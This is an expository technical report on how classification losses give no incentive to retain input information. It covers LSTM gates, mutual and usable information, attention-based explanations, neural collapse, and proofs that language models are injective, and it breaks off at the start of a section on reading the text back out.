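# Why sequence classifiers discard input information, and what that does to the readability of their representations

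## What it means for a hidden state to keep information about its input

A sequence classifier is a model that reads a sequence, such as a sentence, and outputs one label for the whole sequence. Typical uses are sorting film reviews into positive and negative, news articles by subject, or hospital discharge notes by diagnosis. In training, an optimiser adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the correct labels for a set of example texts. The training objective, which the optimiser tries to improve, measures only how well the outputs match the labels. But to get from the words to the label, the network computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every word position, which raises the question of how much information about the original word that vector still contains.

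Whether a hidden state keeps information about its input matters because people use hidden states to explain a classifier's decisions. Many classifiers give each position a weight, and someone who wants to know why a review was classified as positive can look up the words at the positions with the largest weights. This only works if the hidden state at the position of "superb" stands for "superb". Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, argued that it often does not in recurrent classifiers trained on labels alone, and that this is why such weights had proved to be poor explanations. Judging their argument requires defining "keeping information", because the phrase can mean several different things.

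### One review on its way to a label

For example, a single-layer bidirectional LSTM with attention, the kind of network that Tutek and Šnajder studied, might have to classify the review "a slow but superb film", whose correct label is positive.

The network first looks up each word's embedding in a table. An embedding is a vector that represents the word without its context, so "film" has the same embedding in every review. In Tutek and Šnajder's models, each embedding has 300 numbers.

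The embeddings then go through the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that processes words one at a time and carries a running state from each word to the next. "Bidirectional" means two of these networks are used, one working from left to right and the other from right to left. At each position, their two vectors of 150 numbers are joined into one hidden state. The hidden state at "film" therefore depends on "film" and everything before it, and the one at "slow" also depends on the later word "superb" through the right-to-left pass.

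Next comes attention. In the additive version, for which *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) gives the equations, a small network computes a score for each hidden state hₜ, and a softmax (exponentiate every score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into attention weights αₜ that sum to 1. For the review the weights might be 0.05 for "a", 0.20 for "slow", 0.10 for "but", 0.55 for "superb" and 0.10 for "film". The network multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds up the results:

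s = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α₅h₅

A linear output layer converts s into a single raw score, the logit. If the logit is 1.75, the probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + e^−1.75), or about 0.85.

The 0.55 weight on "superb" multiplies a hidden state that already contains information from the rest of the sentence, so it doesn't show that the word alone accounts for 55% of the decision. Tutek and Šnajder themselves note that the weights pertain to the word in context. The 0.10 weight on "film" likewise applies to a vector that may well contain information about "superb".

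### How an LSTM forgets

An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step. The cell state cₜ preserves information over many steps, and the hidden state hₜ is the part of it that the rest of the network gets to use. In the standard form, as van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate*, write it, the updates are

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

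where ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number and c̃ₜ is the new material computed from the current embedding and the previous hidden state. The letters f, i and o stand for three gates, vectors of values between 0 and 1. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes their jobs plainly: the forget gate sets how much of the old cell state survives, the input gate how much new material enters, and the output gate how much of the cell passes into the hidden state. The original LSTM had no forget gate. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, added it because on long unbroken inputs the cell state could grow without limit until the network broke down.

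An LSTM's cell state stays constant forever if the forget gate is exactly 1 and the input gate is exactly 0, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes. If the forget gate is below 1, old content decays. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby calculate the decay for a simplified LSTM that has only a forget gate. Under the usual starting settings, the gate is around 0.73, and about 4% of a stored value remains after ten steps with no new input (0.7311¹⁰ ≈ 0.044). With the gate at 0.9987, a starting value suited to long sequences, 97% remains after twenty steps. Training can then move the gates in either direction.

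Tutek and Šnajder argue in a footnote that the LSTM has a built-in bias towards forgetting, because its gates can't be expected to stay fully open all the time. This is true, but the forget gate acts only on what came from earlier words. In the left-to-right pass, a low forget gate at "film" clears out the earlier word "superb" and leaves the state more about "film" than it would otherwise have been. A word is weakened in the hidden state at its own position by a low input gate, a low output gate, or a large amount of material from neighbouring words. Decay over many steps mostly affects the state at the end of the sequence, which van der Westhuizen and Lasenby call a lossy summary because it compresses a text of any length into a fixed-length vector. Shrinking a value also doesn't make it unrecoverable, even if it is multiplied by 0.04.

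### Measuring what is left, in bits

Information theory offers a way to put a number on this. Suppose that half the reviews in some collection end in "film" and half in "movie", and that the hidden state at the last position always falls into one of two groups, A or B. (Real hidden states vary continuously; two groups keep the arithmetic short.) The joint probabilities are:

| | State A | State B | Total |
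|---|---|---|---|
| "film" | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| "movie" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable before anyone has observed anything else. For the word W it is H(W) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), which for two equally likely words comes to 1 bit, the value of one yes-or-no question. Conditional entropy, H(W|Z), is the average uncertainty that remains once the state Z is known. In state A the word is "film" with probability 0.8 and "movie" with probability 0.2, which leaves −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits. State B is the mirror image, so the average is 0.72 as well. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

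I(W;Z) = H(W) − H(W|Z) ≈ 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits

With natural logarithms, the mutual information is about 0.19 nats. If "film" always led to A and "movie" always to B, it would be the full 1 bit. If all four cells held 0.25, it would be zero. That loss wouldn't hurt a sentiment classifier, because swapping one word for the other doesn't change whether a review is positive.

*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) bases its analysis on two properties of mutual information that also matter for the rest of this report. First, invertible transformations leave mutual information unchanged, so rescaling or scrambling a vector in a way that can be undone keeps the same number of bits. Second, by the data processing inequality, if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y). Once a computation loses information about the input,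 no later computation on the result can recover it.

In a layered network, information about the input cannot increase from one layer to the next, provided we treat the *whole layer* as a single variable. For the film review, that variable is all five hidden states together.

The hidden state at a single position is under no such restriction, because the network also computes it from the words at other positions. Suppose someone replaces "superb" with a blank. The embedding of the blank carries no information about the missing word, but the hidden state at the blank can still carry some, because "slow but" makes a word of praise more likely than "tedious". This is consistent with the inequality, since that information was already in the other embeddings.

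In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) observed this in trained transformers, which update every word's vector through a stack of layers in which positions exchange information. When they trained one by masked language modelling (predicting words hidden or replaced in the input), the information that a position held about its own input word fell through the lower layers and then recovered in the top two. They point out that an entire layer cannot regain information that earlier layers lost, so the information the position recovered must have come from the surrounding words.

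A word may be missing from the hidden state at its own position but still be readable from the hidden state at a neighbouring position. A low figure for one position therefore does not show that the network as a whole has discarded the word.

### Three senses of keeping a word

In the weakest sense, a hidden state retains a word if the word is *recoverable in principle*. This means that different words always lead to different hidden states, so some function, however complicated, maps the hidden state back to the word. In the notation above, H(W|h) = 0. This condition does not guarantee that anyone could find or run that function.

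A more practical meaning is that a *simple decoder* can recover the word. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this exact. Fix a family V of permitted decoders, for example all linear ones. Each decoder assigns probabilities to the possible words, and its loss is the average of −log(probability assigned to the true word). Write H_V(W) for the lowest loss that the family can reach without seeing the hidden state, and H_V(W|h) for the lowest it can reach with it. The usable information is then

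I_V(h → W) = H_V(W) − H_V(W|h)

This equals ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible decoder, but it can be far smaller when V is restricted. The paper's example is an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with its subject as the plain text but almost no usable information for a reader who cannot decrypt it.

A hidden state can be coded this way. Suppose it consists of two numbers. The first is +1 or −1 depending on the tone of the earlier words, and both values are equally likely whichever word comes last. The second equals the first if the last word is "film" and is its opposite if the last word is "movie". The product of the two numbers is therefore always +1 for "film" and −1 for "movie", so the mutual information between the state and the last word is 1 bit. A decoder restricted to logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the two numbers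 into a probability, can do no better than output one half for every state, so the usable information is zero.

If further computation multiplied the two numbers, the same decoder would succeed when given the product. So usable information, unlike mutual information, can increase from one layer to the next. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not contradict the data processing inequality, because the extra step creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

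The most literal and demanding sense is that the hidden state *lies close to the word's embedding*, so that the squared distance ‖hₜ − eₜ‖² is small. Tutek and Šnajder add this distance as a penalty in one of their experiments and call it tying. A rotation can remove this closeness while preserving the other two properties. Suppose the embedding of "film" is (1, 0), the embedding of "movie" is (0, 1), and the network rotates every embedding 90° anticlockwise. "Film" becomes (0, 1) and "movie" becomes (−1, 0). The rotation can be undone, so the mutual information is still 1 bit and a linear decoder can recover the word without error. But the hidden state for "film" is now at a squared distance of 2 from its own embedding and is identical to the embedding of "movie", so someone who read it by finding the nearest embedding would get the wrong word.

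If a hidden state's distance from its input word's embedding is less than half the distance from that embedding to any other, the nearest embedding is always that of the right word. Near-synonyms may have embeddings that are very close together, so a low *average* distance does not guarantee that this lookup will recover the word. Tutek and Šnajder penalise distance but measure the result with an estimate of mutual information, and linking the two requires an argument.

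### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two standards for explanations that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can meet one standard without meeting the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation. If that explanation is unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

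In the film example, an attention map that highlights "superb" is plausible, but it is faithful only if the network relied on that word. Suppose that "film" appeared mostly in favourable training reviews and "movie" in hostile ones, and that the classifier had come to rely on the difference. A map that highlighted "film" would then be faithful, even though most people would find it implausible.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation, and people who do not know can only report what looks sensible to them. They also warn against assuming without evidence that any method is transparent, and give attention as an example. They think faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong on some inputs. *Natural Language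 Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies these distinctions to a newer method that puts a model's internal states into words, where a description such as the model "deciding to soften bad news" can be highly plausible and still unfaithful. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still rely on indirect tests of faithfulness that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary across tasks and models.

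Tutek and Šnajder are not entirely consistent about faithfulness. They begin with the usual definition, that a faithful measure represents the true reasoning behind the decision. To make this more concrete, they imagine an oracle that sorts the words of a text into relevant and irrelevant as a human reader would, and they call attention faithful if it puts most of its weight on the relevant words. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standards, this tests plausibility, and the faithful map that highlighted "film" would fail it.

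### The claim in three links

Tutek and Šnajder's argument has three steps. The loss for sequence classification does not reward a network for retaining its input. Hidden states therefore drift away from the words at their positions. As a result, explanations that treat a hidden state as if it were its word are misleading. The argument covers only recurrent networks with attention that assign one of two labels to a single text. Tutek and Šnajder state the first step flatly, but they say only that they "believe" it leads to a gap between input and hidden vectors, and then to poorer interpretability. Their conclusion calls the missing word-level objective the "likely" cause.

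Each link can fail separately. A training loss that doesn't reward keeping a word doesn't necessarily penalise keeping it, so a network may retain much of its input simply because nothing in training removed it. "Drift" could mean any of the three kinds of loss, and the rotated vector has moved a long way without losing any information that a linear decoder could recover.

The last link is also difficult because retention concerns only what a hidden state has kept from its own word, while an explanation can also go wrong because of what the state has picked up from other words. Tutek and Šnajder call this lateral leakage. For example, a decoder might recover "film" from its hidden state without error, even though that state pushes the label towards positive only because of information that leaked from "superb".

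## Why a classification loss gives no credit for keeping the input

Tutek and Šnajder begin their argument with the claim that sequence classification gives a network no incentive to retain its input. They do not derive this claim, though the derivation takes only a few lines.

### What the loss is made of

Let X be a text, Y its label and Z a hidden representation that the network computes from the text. Z can be all the hidden states of a layer together, or the single vector s that attention passes to the output layer. The rest of the network uses a value z to compute a probability q(y|z) for each label y. The standard classification loss, cross-entropy, is the average of −log₂ q(y|z) over all texts, where y is the correct label. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) interprets the loss on one text as the number of bits needed to write down the correct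 label in a code built from the model's predictions. For the review "a slow but superb film", the classifier gave the correct label, positive, a probability of 0.85, so the loss is −log₂ 0.85 ≈ 0.23 bits.

Several texts may lead to the same z, and among those texts the labels have some true frequencies p(y|z). The average code length is lowest when the predictions q match these frequencies, and it then equals their entropy. Any mismatch lengthens the code by an amount called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, as *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) sets out. Averaged over all z, the loss is therefore

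L = H(Y|Z) + D

where D is the average KL divergence between the true frequencies and the output layer's predictions.

The first term splits again. The network computes Z from X alone, so someone who already knows the text learns nothing more about the label from z. In symbols, H(Y|X) = H(Y|X,Z). The gap between H(Y|Z) and H(Y|X) is then H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z), which is the definition of the conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z). Substituting gives

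L = H(Y|X) + I(X;Y|Z) + D

H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the label that remains after reading the whole text, for example because people disagree about mixed reviews. Training can't change it, and *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) treats it as a constant. It is also the lowest reachable loss, which *Rethinking Softmax with Cross-Entropy* (Qin, Kim and Gedeon, 2019) gives as log M − I(X;Y) for M equally common labels, where I(X;Y) is the mutual information between text and label. The second term, I(X;Y|Z), is the label information that was in the text but is missing from Z. D is the extra loss from an output layer that makes poor use of the information still in Z.

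The amount of information that Z keeps about the text, I(X;Z), appears nowhere in the sum.

### Two encoders with the same loss

Suppose a collection consists of four equally common reviews: "superb film", "superb movie", "dull film" and "dull movie". The label is positive for 90% of the "superb" reviews and 10% of the "dull" ones, and the noun doesn't change these percentages. An encoder, the part of the network that computes Z, could keep any of the following.

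| What Z holds | Information about the text | Label information lost | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words | 2 bits | 0 | 0.47 bits |
| Only the probability of "positive" (0.9 or 0.1) | 1 bit | 0 | 0.47 bits |
| Only the noun | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |

The encoder that copies the input and the encoder that keeps only the probability reach the same minimum loss. The encoder that keeps the noun holds as many bits about the text as the one that keeps the probability, but those bits don't help predict the label, so its loss is no lower than if it kept nothing.

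These figures assume the best possible output layer. A real classifier has a linear one, which may do badly with a raw copy of the words, and that would show up in D. Adding one number to the copying encoder's output fixes this. Let Z consist of the correct logit followed by a copy of the embeddings, and let the output layer have a weight of 1 on the logit and 0 on everything else. The loss is again at its minimum, and its gradient with respect to the copied numbers is zero, so the loss gives gradient descent no signal to strengthen or remove the copy.

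An input sentence carries far more information than its label. In the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences, Tutek and Šnajder report an average length of 17 words and a vocabulary of 17,310. Specifying one of 17,310 equally likely words takes log₂ 17,310 ≈ 14.1 bits, so specifying 17 takes about 239 bits, while a binary label takes at most 1. The 239 bits are an upper bound, since some words are far more common than others and each word makes some of its neighbours more likely. Even if the true figure were a quarter of that, the label would account for at most 1 bit out of about 60.

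### The smallest representation that will do

A representation Z of an input X is *sufficient* for the label Y if I(X;Y|Z) = 0, meaning Z has lost no information about the label. A sufficient representation is *minimal* if it can be computed from every other sufficient representation, so it contains nothing superfluous. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) proves that the label probabilities p(Y|X) are the minimal sufficient representation. For K labels, these probabilities have at most K − 1 free dimensions, so a single number is enough for a binary label.

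A single number can hold a lot of information. If no two sentences have exactly the same probability of being positive, then that probability, written to enough decimal places, identifies the sentence. Even the minimal representation then retains the whole text in principle, although nobody could read a word like "film" from the digits. So if a network keeps only what the label needs, this suggests that the words will be hard to recover, but does not by itself imply that they are unrecoverable.

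The paper also claims that, with unlimited data, any encoder and decoder trained for prediction will collapse onto at most K − 1 dimensions. Cross-entropy alone does not guarantee this, because the copying encoder in the table reaches the minimum loss without collapsing. The theorem identifies the smallest sufficient representation but does not explain why training would find that one rather than a larger one.

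*i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) provides evidence that a network trained with a classification loss can do well on a hard task without discarding its input. It describes an image classifier that can't discard anything before its final layers. Each block splits its input into two halves, passes one half on unchanged, and adds a function of that half to the other. If the halves are 3 and 5 and the function turns 5 into 12, the outputs are 5 and 15. The 3 can be recovered by recomputing the 12 from the 5 and subtracting it from 15, even if the function itself has no inverse. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, the larger version had an error rate of 24.7%, the same as a standard ResNet, though with about seven times as many parameters. A version of ordinary size reached 26.7%, against 25.2% for a comparable network that does discard information, and its training loss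 fell at much the same rate as the ResNet's. Because the architecture forced the network to keep the input, the experiment can't show what a network does when it is free to discard.

### Even relevant words may earn nothing

The second term in the loss falls to zero as soon as Z holds *one* sufficient set of evidence for the label. Suppose every training review ended with a star rating that always agreed with its label. A classifier that used only the rating would lose no label information, so the loss would give it no credit for also keeping the word "superb", even though that word is clearly relevant to the label.

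Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, make this argument formally and then test it on images. They use a fully invertible network and divide its output into two parts. The first, Zₛ, contains one number per class and determines the prediction. The rest, Zₙ, plays no part in it. Because the network is invertible, the two parts together contain everything in the image, and the chain rule of mutual information gives

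I(X;Y) = I(Y;Zₛ) + I(Y;Zₙ|Zₛ)

Training with cross-entropy raises I(Y;Zₛ). When I(Y;Zₛ) reaches its maximum, I(Y;Zₙ|Zₛ) is zero, but I(Y;Zₙ) can still be large because Zₙ may repeat the label information in another form. This happened in the paper's digit classifier, where a new classifier trained on Zₙ alone was more accurate than the original. Combining Zₛ from one image with Zₙ from another and running the network backwards produced pictures that looked like the second image, yet the network gave them exactly the same class probabilities as the first.

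In a more controlled test, each training image of a handwritten digit had one added pixel whose location gave away the digit. A standard ResNet made no errors on new images with the pixel, but it misclassified 73.8% of images without it. When background textures gave away the digit instead, and were shuffled at test time, the error was 87.8%.

Jacobsen and colleagues then changed the loss. They trained a second classifier to predict the label from Zₙ and trained the main network to make it fail, which moves label information out of Zₙ and into Zₛ. The invertible network's error fell from 57.1% to 34.7% in the pixel test and from 73.7% to 60.0% in the texture test. Their theorem guarantees full protection only if training removes all label information from Zₙ, the change in the data doesn't make Zₙ more informative about the label, and Zₛ and Zₙ together carry no label information that neither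 carries alone.

All of this concerns images, but the algebra is the same for text. This matters for explanations because keeping the words that a human reader would mark as relevant does not necessarily reduce the loss.

### The term that ordinary training leaves out

An objective that does penalise retention exists. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, asked for a short code for X that preserves as much information as possible about Y. In the present notation, the problem is to choose the encoder that minimises

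I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z)

The positive number β sets the weight of the prediction term relative to the compression term. As *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* explains, a β near zero favours compression over prediction, and a very large β does the reverse.

This objective breaks the tie between the encoders for the four reviews. The copy scores 2 − 0.53β and the probability alone scores 1 − 0.53β, so the copy is worse by 1 bit whatever β is. (If β is below about 1.9, keeping nothing is better still, because the weighted label information, 0.53β, is then less than the 1 bit of input information kept.) No encoder can raise I(Y;Z) above I(X;Y), a limit that *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) derives from the data processing inequality. Once an encoder reaches this limit, it can only improve its score by discarding more of the text.

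Cross-entropy corresponds to the bottleneck's prediction term without its compression term. Lowering it raises a lower bound on I(Y;Z), but it has no term for I(X;Z). A bottleneck with a very large β is different, because its compression term still favors the more compressed of two encoders that predict equally well. To penalize keeping input information, ordinary training needs an added term.

Tutek and Šnajder compare their view to the bottleneck theory, which they summarise as saying that neural networks in general extract a compressed representation and discard what is irrelevant. That is a hypothesis about what training does to networks, and it doesn't follow from the loss. Researchers also dispute the measurements of compression relevant to it.

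### What could turn indifference into loss

If the loss neither rewards nor penalizes keeping the words, something else must cause the classifier to discard them. There are several possible causes, some much better supported than others.

Lack of room would not force a hidden state to discard words from an average Treebank sentence. If each of its 300 numbers takes 32 bits of computer memory, the state has space for 9,600 bits, about forty times the most that identifying every word in the sentence could require. Identifying its own word takes only 14 bits. In long documents, though, the single vector s may well be too small. The hospital discharge summaries that Tutek and Šnajder use for anaemia average 1,927 words from a vocabulary of 20,290, so identifying every word could take up to about 27,600 bits. All the hidden states together would still have ample space.

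Weight decay discourages copying more directly, by adding a penalty on the squared size of the network's weights. The two encoders no longer score equally, because the weights that make the copy add to the penalty. At an exact minimum of loss plus penalty, any weight with no effect on the output is zero, because setting it to zero lowers the penalty without changing the loss. How fast an unused weight shrinks in practice depends on the training settings. Tutek and Šnajder list a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.00001. With those values, plain gradient descent would shrink an unused weight by one part in a hundred million per step, or about 0.1% in 100,000 steps. An adaptive optimiser, which rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, can shrink it far faster, because the weight's only gradient comes from the penalty and rescaling enlarges it. However, few weights in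 an LSTM are completely unused, because the matrices that carry the tone of "superb" into the hidden state also carry traces of "film".

Dropout destroys information during training by setting randomly chosen numbers in a layer to zero. If a network stores one bit in a single number and dropout removes that number half the time, only half a bit gets through on average. Minimizing cross-entropy with dropout therefore favors storing label information in several places, which leaves less room for other information. After training, dropout is switched off and all the numbers are available.

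The LSTM's forget gate can also erase a word that doesn't help predict the label, even when erasing it doesn't lower the loss. This mostly affects the word's traces at later positions, not the hidden state at the word's own position.

The loss also pushes hidden states towards the label. For the film review, the gradient of the loss (in nats) with respect to s is −0.15 times the output layer's weight vector w, where 0.15 is the gap between the predicted probability and 1. The hidden state at "film" has an attention weight of 0.10, so its direct share of the gradient is −0.015w. Gradient descent therefore nudges that state towards "positive" in this review and towards "negative" in an unfavourable one. The embedding of "film" is the same in every review, so it can't produce both shifts, but context can. This is a plausible route to the lateral leakage that Tutek and Šnajder describe. It doesn't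 require losing information about "film", because a label component can be added to a vector without erasing what was there.

A classification loss may also remove input information if the feature space is cramped. Baena, Drumetz and Gripon (2022), in *Preserving Fine-Grain Feature Information in Classification via Entropic Regularization*, point out that cross-entropy keeps pushing features away from the decision boundary after the classes are separate, until they pile up at two extremes. The values in an LSTM's hidden state lie between −1 and 1, so they also have extremes where they can pile up. The paper reports training a network on photographs labelled only as older or younger than 36, then trying to recover exact ages from its features at each stage of training. The error in the recovered ages at first fell along with the classification error, but it soon reached a minimum and then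 rose significantly while the classification error stayed the same. When they added a term to the loss that favours varied features, the error in the ages stayed low.

This is good evidence that ordinary training can remove detail the label doesn't need, including some that the network had earlier made available. But the features in this experiment were one-dimensional, so a single number had to hold both the exact age and the two-way label. A hidden state with 300 numbers has much more room for both. The experiment also measured what one method could recover, not mutual information. Baena and colleagues relate the result to an account in which the network first fits the labels in a short phase, then compresses its features in a much longer one. Some versions of that account attribute the compression to gradient noise, the randomness that comes from updating the weights on small samples of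 the data. That is a conjecture about how networks train, and the decomposition of the loss neither supports it nor rules it out.

### Neural collapse

Classifiers lose the most detail late in training. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 image classifiers, using three types of network and seven datasets, and kept training them long after they had stopped making errors on the training images. As the loss approached zero, the last-layer vectors of all the training images in a class converged on the class average. The class averages moved to equal distances from their common centre and spread as far apart in angle as possible. With two classes, this puts the averages at opposite points.

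The decomposition helps explain this. In a finite training set where every text occurs once, each text has one label, so its label probability is either 0 or 1. The minimal sufficient representation of *that* dataset therefore takes only two values, and neural collapse amounts to the network learning this representation.

Papyan and colleagues observed the collapse but did not prove that it must happen. In their theorems, they assumed that the vectors have collapsed and that the class averages are arranged symmetrically, then derived that the output weights line up with the class averages and that the classifier picks the class with the nearest average. They trained every network with weight decay and without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for collapse. Proofs that collapse occurs under explicit conditions came later. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites one for wide networks trained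 with weight decay and another showing that collapse is globally optimal in deep regularised ResNets and transformers. Both involve regularisation, which fits the argument so far, since the minimum of the cross-entropy alone doesn't favour the collapsed solution. The second result describes only the optimum, and a network that stops training early may be far from it.

A fully trained text classifier has not necessarily erased its words. In the classifier that Tutek and Šnajder studied, the last-layer vector is s, the weighted sum of the words' hidden states, so s can collapse while the hidden states still differ. Suppose a two-word review has hidden states (1, 1) and (1, −1) with equal attention weights, and another has (1, 3) and (1, −3). Both give s = (1, 0). *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) also confirmed collapse on training data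 but found that it failed to appear on test images for a ResNet trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset, and people mostly want explanations for texts that the model hasn't seen before. Finally, Papyan and colleagues measured variation within classes *relative to* variation between them. This ratio can approach zero without reaching it, so small differences within a class can remain, even if they are hard to read.

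### What other objectives reward at one position

The decomposition holds for any target. If a model has to predict T instead of the label Y, the loss is H(T|X) + I(X;T|Z) + D. A training objective therefore penalises a network for losing information only when that information is about the target. This shows what each objective should reward in theory, but not how trained networks differ when measured.

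In next-word prediction, the target at each position is the following word. *Lossless Compression* (Wan, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a paper on time series, contrasts this with classification. The next-symbol losses add up to the code length of the entire sequence, so a model has to capture the whole distribution to do well, whereas a perfect classifier may rely on a few features and ignore the rest. Next-word prediction therefore gives credit for up to 14 bits per position, compared with 1 bit per sentence for classification. But the hidden state at "film" gets that credit for predicting what comes after "film". Mostly the same words follow "film" and "movie", so the objective gives little credit for distinguishing them.

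Masked language modelling comes closer to rewarding a state for holding its own word. A blanked-out position has no word to keep, so the loss there rewards predicting the word from its context. However, as Tutek and Šnajder note, the standard procedure replaces some of the selected words with random ones and leaves others unchanged. Nothing marks which visible words are genuine, so the network predicts best by keeping the visible word as evidence and weighing it against the context. The loss has no term for positions that weren't selected. Wan and colleagues make the same criticism of the equivalent task for time series, where the loss doesn't constrain the unmasked positions.

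A translation encoder has to keep most of the content words because the translation depends on them, but it can merge words that the target language doesn't distinguish. French uses "film" for both "film" and "movie", so an English-to-French encoder could treat them as identical with little or no increase in loss. The decoder can usually consult the hidden states at every position, so the encoder gets credit for keeping a word even if the information about it has moved to a neighbouring word's hidden state.

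An autoencoder has to reproduce its own input, so T = X. Nothing about X is uncertain once X is known, so the loss reduces to H(X|Z) + D. Every lost bit now raises the loss, up to the full 239 bits for the Treebank sentence. *Capacity-Approaching Autoencoders for Communications* (2020) derives a closely related formula for messages sent over a noisy channel, in which the loss is the entropy of the message, minus the mutual information between what enters the channel and what leaves it, plus the decoder's divergence. Even with this loss, a decoder that reads the whole layer may find "film" in the hidden state at "superb". An objective rewards a state for keeping its own word only if each word has to be predicted from the hidden state at that position alone. Even then, a trainable output layer can learn to undo a rotation, so the loss may be just as low when the state is nowhere near its word's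 embedding.

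## Proofs that the input can still be recovered, and what mutual information estimates measure

A classification loss does not depend on whether hidden states keep the words, so it does not settle how much information a trained network loses. Decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots, lose nothing in the strictest sense. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a model almost surely gives any two different prompts different hidden states at their last token (a word or a piece of a word). The map from prompts to states is therefore injective, and the last state determines the entire prompt.

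In a decoder-only model, the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position. It is therefore the last-token state of the text so far, and the theorem applies to it too. In "a slow but superb film", the state at "film" determines every word in the phrase, so all of them can be recovered in principle. The theorem gives no reason to interpret a weight on that state as a weight on "film" rather than on any of the words before it.

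### Why two prompts almost never share a state

The proof holds the prompts fixed and treats the model's parameters θ as the variable. For two different prompts s and s′, with last-token states r(s; θ) and r(s′; θ), define

g(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide when g(θ) = 0. Every component of the model is *real-analytic* in its parameters, meaning that around each point a convergent power series gives its exact values. Sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic, so g is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume. For example, suppose a toy model has two parameters, a and b, and one prompt leads to the state ab while the other leads to a². Then g = (ab − a²)² is zero only on the lines a = 0 and a = b, and a point picked at random in the plane has probability zero of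 falling on either line.

Nikolaou and colleagues still have to show that g is not zero everywhere, and one parameter setting that separates the two prompts is enough. If the prompts differ in their last token, they switch off the rest of the network, so that the last state is that token's embedding plus a code for its position. If the prompts first differ earlier, they make one attention head attend from the last position to the mismatch, so that the last states differ.

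The weights that give two different prompts the same representation form a set of measure zero, so random starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution fall in that set with probability zero. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the union of these sets over all pairs of prompts also has measure zero.

A step of gradient descent also has probability zero of moving the weights onto a collision. The step moves θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size and L is the loss. To reach the collision set with positive probability, it would have to flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. The determinant of the step's Jacobian (its matrix of derivatives) gives the factor by which the step stretches or shrinks small volumes. This determinant is also real-analytic and isn't zero everywhere, so outside a set of measure zero the step is locally reversible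 and can't flatten a region in this way. The same argument applies to any finite number of steps with sizes between 0 and 1, and to any choice of mini-batches, the small samples used to compute gradients in practice.

The theorem is compatible with neural collapse because it covers only a finite number of training steps. The representations of two reviews of the same class can move closer together with every step without ever coinciding.

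### Billions of comparisons without a collision

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They drew 100,000 prompts from four collections of text and code and compared the states of every pair, about 5 billion in all, in three sizes each of GPT-2 and Gemma 3 and in several other models. No two states came within 10⁻⁶ of each other, their threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, and again found no collisions. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B. The closest pairs they inspected in two of the larger models were mostly snippets of code that differed only by a few line breaks at the end.

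One of their tests bears on classification because it holds the output fixed. They put each of 10,000 different passages before a request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", so that the next token was always "dog". The last-layer states were still at least 3.5 apart in Mistral-7B and 6.2 apart in Llama-3.1-8B, so identical predictions don't require identical states. But these models learned by predicting words, so the test can't show how far apart a classifier's states would be.

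Storing the weights in 8 or 4 bits produced no collisions either. Nikolaou and colleagues write that this more than doubled the minimum distances between states. Their figures support this for 8 bits, but for 4 bits they support it in only one of the three models with a full-precision comparison. Raw distances are also hard to interpret, because they grow whenever the state vectors get longer.

### Reading the text back out

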